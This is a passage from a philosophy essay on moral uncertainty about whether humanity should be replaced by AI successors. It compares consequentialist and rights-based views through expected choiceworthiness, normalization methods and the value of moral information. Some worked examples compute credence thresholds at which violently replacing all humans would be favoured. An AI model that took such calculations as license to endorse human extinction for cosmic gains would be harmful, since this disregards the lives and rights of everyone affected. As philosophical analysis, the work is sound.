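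If an immediate replacement would be violent and waiting would lead to a later succession that wrongs nobody, the rights-based view clearly favours waiting. We still need to know how much weight this reason to wait has against the loss a consequentialist would count from delay.

### When the cosmic numbers dominate

If waiting yields no new information and adds no danger, the only loss for a consequentialist is from the delay itself. A year's delay loses less than a billionth of the attainable value, but that is still more than 3 × 10²⁰ lives, even on Bostrom's biological estimate for the Virgo Supercluster.

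For a consequentialist, the gain from learning and the loss from delay both scale with the size of the universe, so its size cancels out when the two are compared. The wrong done to 8 billion people doesn't scale this way. If someone gives equal credence to consequentialism and to rights, that wrong balances one year's delay only if each person wronged counts as much as about 4 × 10¹⁰ lives. A year's delay loses a tiny fraction of the total but a very large number of lives, so someone who is unsure about rights needs a reason to compare fractions rather than numbers of lives.

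Each killing might count for more than one lost life. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a version of ordinary morality on which killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. Suppose that the two views agree about how bad it is to let someone die, and that failing to create a life is equally bad. Killing everyone is then as bad as losing 8 × 10¹² lives, and a year's wait is right only for someone whose credence in the rights-based view is above about 99.9999975 percent. If the two views instead agree about how bad it is to kill, each life lost to delay counts 1,000 times as much, and the required credence rises to about 99.9999999975 percent.

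The gap widens further if waiting carries a hazard. If the supercluster supported 10²³ people at a time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, it would hold 10³⁰ lives. Waiting a century at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would lose nearly a tenth of those lives in expectation. With equal credence in consequences and rights, each wrong would have to count as much as about 10¹⁹ lives to balance that loss.

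MacAskill and colleagues quote another example of this pattern, from Brian Hedden, in which someone is unsure whether to maximize total or average happiness. She can increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If a unit of total happiness counts the same as a unit of average happiness, she should do it unless she is over 99.9999999916 percent confident that average happiness is what matters.

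Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, make this charge against expected choiceworthiness in general. They imagine a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One contains a person who will certainly die without help, and the other has a 50 percent chance of containing four people. The robot assigns 99 percent credence to a utilitarian theory, which the vast majority of its stakeholders favour, and 1 percent to a theory of strict duties. Leaving the one person scores −1 on the utilitarian theory and −10,000 on the strict theory. Leaving the possible four scores −2 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for leaving the one and −11.98 for leaving the possible four, so the robot saves the one person, even though the theory it considers 99 percent likely favours entering the other room.

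Strict duties outweigh utilitarianism in that example. In the case of succession, consequentialism could outweigh rights instead, and Szabo and colleagues mention longtermism as another source of extreme scores. They suggest replacing the average with the median or with a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme scores. They prove that a theory with little credence can never dominate a weighted median in this way. But with only two theories, the median follows whichever has more than half the credence. Someone with 51 percent credence in consequentialism would have to support killing everyone for the slightest gain, so the median has the same flaw that made following one's favourite theory look reckless.

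### Putting both views on the same scale

Normalization still averages the theories' scores but rescales them first, so that no theory dominates merely because its numbers are larger. The simplest method, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed, gives every theory the same range, such as 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

On the consequentialist view, let an immediate replacement be 1 and a future containing nothing of value be 0. At Ord's rate, waiting a century is then worth about 1 − 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. On the rights-based view, let replacement be the worst possible act, at 0, and let waiting be 1. Waiting is better if

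p > (1 − p) × 1.8 × 10⁻⁸,

which is true for any p above about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million.

A small credence in the rights-based view is enough to favor waiting only because the consequentialist has almost nothing at stake. This separates the argument from similar-looking ones that make people suspicious of moral uncertainty. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, objects to anyone who thinks we should act as if they are right once we admit a non-zero chance that they are. Because the consequentialist has so little at stake, other unlikely theories could also tip the decision against waiting. Someone who cares about a one in 50 million chance that the rights-based view is true should also ask how likely it is that delaying the creation of AIs seriously wrongs those AIs.

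Waiting loses much more consequentialist value when there is a yearly hazard of catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, immediate replacement would end it, and we still learn nothing by waiting. Waiting a century then loses 9.5 percent of the consequentialist value, and p has to exceed about 9 percent. The table gives the threshold for other cases, on the assumption that the rights-based view doesn't hold people who wait responsible for a catastrophe they didn't cause.

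| Hazard per year | Credence in rights needed to wait 10 years | Credence in rights needed to wait 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0000002% | 0.000002% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 39% |

All these thresholds would be higher if waiting might still end in a violent replacement. With an even chance of that, waiting is worth only 0.5 on the rights-based view, and the threshold for a century-long wait at a hazard of 0.1 percent rises from 9 to 16 percent.

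### Equal ranges or equal spread

Giving theories equal ranges can make a theory that only classes acts as permitted or forbidden far too influential. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99 percent credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 percent in a theory that forbids all lies. If the ranges are equal, lying is as bad on the second theory as all that agony is on the first, so she shouldn't lie even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001 percent.

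Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalize variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. They argue that dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation comes closest to giving each theory "equal say". The theory that forbids lying puts nearly every option at one extreme or the other, so its scores are widely spread for their range. Equalizing variance therefore shrinks them more than it shrinks utilitarian scores, which cluster in the middle with a few extreme outliers.

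For a succession, the choice between range and variance matters much less than which options people include. In the earlier example, replacing humanity now is worth 0.5 to a consequentialist, and a permanent ban on succession is worth 0.4. Waiting a century without learning anything is worth very slightly less than 0.5, and deliberately destroying civilization is worth 0. On the rights-based view, waiting and the ban are both fine, while replacement and destruction are equally terrible. The table shows the credence in rights above which waiting is better than replacing humanity now, if there is no hazard and each option has equal weight.

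| Options included | Equal ranges | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Replace now, wait | 50% | 50% |
| Replace now, wait, permanent ban | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace now, wait, permanent ban, destroy civilization | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

When replacing and waiting are the only options, normalization makes the difference between them span the consequentialist's whole scale. A loss of two parts in 100 million then counts as much as killing everyone on Earth. Adding a ban as an option, even if nobody intends to choose it, widens the range of values the scale covers, so the loss becomes tiny again.

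The threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁸ therefore depends on using a broad scale, which includes options much worse than a delay. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer a narrow scale, which covers only the options people actually have, because nobody can survey every conceivable act. They admit that, on a narrow scale, adding or removing an option can change which of the others is best. In a debate about succession, people could usually choose a ban, so considering only two options seems artificial. But anyone who argues that normalization favours waiting should specify which other options they include.

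### Why normalization is disputed

One objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly. If far more is at stake on one theory than on another, a method that hides this misrepresents the choice. MacAskill and colleagues largely agree, and use variance only where there is no fact about how the theories compare. They think theories can sometimes be compared. Suppose someone who cared only about humans comes to think that other animals matter too. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals used to be worth 100 to her, and is now worth 500. She cares about humans as much as before, but if we force both theories onto a scale from 0 to 100, the value of the 100 humans drops from 100 to 20.

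Something similar would happen to a consequentialist who started to include AIs in her moral calculations. If she concludes that the universe could hold 10³⁸ simulated minds at a time, normalization gives each human life less weight. She could reasonably object that she cares about humans as much as before and that more is now at stake.

It is less clear whether consequentialist and rights-based views have enough in common to compare. If one ordinary death is equally bad on both views, they share a unit, and the cosmic numbers dominate again. If the views differ even on what makes a death bad, they may have no shared unit, and normalization looks more reasonable. Splitting credence between these possibilities doesn't work as a compromise. With 90 percent credence in the normalized comparison and 10 percent in counting lives, counting lives still supplies nearly all of the average. MacAskill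 and colleagues find it somewhat plausible that the higher-stakes comparison should decide in such cases, but worry that this becomes fanatical when credence in that comparison is very small.

Gustafsson points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that people who normalize by variance can make a series of choices that is worse, on every theory they find at all plausible, than the opposite series. This could matter for a succession because people would decide again each time they considered extending the wait. If they rescaled both views for every decision, they might give up a great deal by waiting and then carry out the violent replacement anyway, which would be bad on both views.

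In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill describes their joint search for a principled way to rescale each theory separately, and concedes that in a certain sense it failed. The post also covers bargaining methods, such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which choose a compromise as if each theory had a representative negotiating on its behalf.

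Absolute prohibitions cause trouble for any average across moral theories. If replacement is infinitely wrong on one theory, the slightest credence in that theory outweighs every finite gain. The average is undefined if replacement is also infinitely right on another theory.

### When no comparison is needed

So far, we have assumed that the consequentialist prefers to act. But if people expect to learn enough from waiting to outweigh both the hazard and the delay, C(wait) is higher than C(replace). Waiting is then better on both the consequentialist and the rights-based view, so the inequality holds for every value of p, whatever scale we use.

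| | Counting in lives | Rescaling both views from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism favours waiting | Wait, whatever p is | Wait, whatever p is |
| Consequentialism favours acting | Replace now, unless p is extremely close to 1 | Wait if p is above the threshold, which is about 9% for a century at a hazard of 0.1% a year |

The dispute about normalization therefore matters only in the bottom row. Someone can show that a violent replacement would be wrong this year without settling that dispute, if they can show that learning is worth the risk. In the earlier example with perfect information and a hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting up to 336 years was better than replacing humanity immediately, so both views would be in the top row for any shorter wait that produced the answer.

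Consequentialist and rights-based views may both favour waiting this year but disagree later. Suppose people study AI minds until more study is no longer worth the hazard. In the example where the error rate fell by 2 percent a year, that took about a century, and the evidence was then right 93 percent of the time. If the evidence is favourable, a consequentialist values replacing humanity at 0.93 and keeping the human future at 0.4. If replacement would still be violent, the rights-based view values it at 0 and keeping the human future at 1. On these values, people should refuse only if p, their credence in the rights-based view, is above about 35 percent. Someone with a 20 percent credence would therefore wait today but support the killing in a hundred years. Finding a kind of succession that wrongs nobody would prevent this conflict. It would help even people who are mostly consequentialists,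 because it would remove the main moral risk in their plan.

The top row also assumes that the rights-based view favours waiting. If humanity would die out only because everyone freely chose not to have children, that view may not count against starting now. R(wait) and R(replace) are then equal, and the choice depends only on the consequentialist view, even for someone 99 percent sure of the rights-based one. If people were keeping conscious AIs captive while they studied them, the rights-based view might count against waiting. The two views could then disagree even when learning was clearly worth the hazard, and people would need a way to compare them after all.

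### Learning whether people have rights

People could also try to find out whether the rights-based view is true. MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as any argument, experience or intuition that ought to change someone's basic moral beliefs. They argue that people can calculate its value in the same way as the value of a weather forecast.

Their example is a foundation that can spend $10 million on either malaria nets or a campaign to free hens from cages. Its director thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the hens' conditions matter, so she would choose the nets. But if they do matter, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the nets, so she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out for certain. A source that is right 90 percent of the time would be worth about $2.3 million to her, and one that is right 75 percent of the time about $300,000. At 70 percent,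 the source would be worth nothing, because she would choose the nets whatever she learned from it.

The same reasoning applies to a violent replacement. Suppose that replacement can only ever be violent, so merely postponing it does nothing for the victims' rights. Suppose also that, to a consequentialist, replacing humanity now is worth 1 and never replacing it is worth 0.8, the same ratio as 0.5 to 0.4 in the earlier example. On the rights-based view, replacing is worth 0 and not replacing is worth 1. Someone should then refuse for good if p is above one in six. If p is 5 percent, they should replace humanity now, unless they can learn more.

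If study could settle the question, they should be willing to spend up to about 54 years on it at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, because the accumulated risk takes that long to outweigh the 5 percent chance that study would stop them from doing something terrible. If the answer is right only 90 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 28 years. Below about 79 percent, they should not wait at all, because even an answer in favour of rights would leave p below one in six.

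These limits assume that both views share a scale from 0 to 1, so all the objections to normalization apply to them. If we count in lives instead, moral study is worth hardly any delay, unless it also helps answer the consequentialist's own questions. Research on whether AIs are conscious might help with both views, since it bears on how valuable their civilization would be and on whether they have claims of their own.

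It is also hard to know how reliable moral study is. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study changed one's mind, and how much difference the changes made. This test could mislead someone easily swayed by new arguments, though MacAskill and colleagues point out that people also cling to old beliefs out of self-interest or conformity.

People also cannot expect in advance that study will make them less confident in rights. If someone has a 5 percent credence in rights today and reasons well, the credences they might end up with average 5 percent. An enthusiast for succession who funds a century of moral philosophy to overcome the public's scruples is planning to persuade people rather than to learn from it.

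A defender of rights may object that postponing a killing to find out whether the victims have a right to life already treats that right as something they must prove. On this view, a study that makes people's rights look unlikely doesn't permit anyone to kill them, just as a surgeon who comes to doubt that refusals matter may not operate on someone who has refused. But this objection is part of the rights-based view, so it can't settle the matter for someone who is unsure whether that view is true. Such a person could still accept the weaker rule that killing requires a much higher standard of proof than waiting. On the 0 to 1 scale, multiplying the weight of the wrong of killing everyone by ten would lower the credence needed to refuse from one in six to one in 51.
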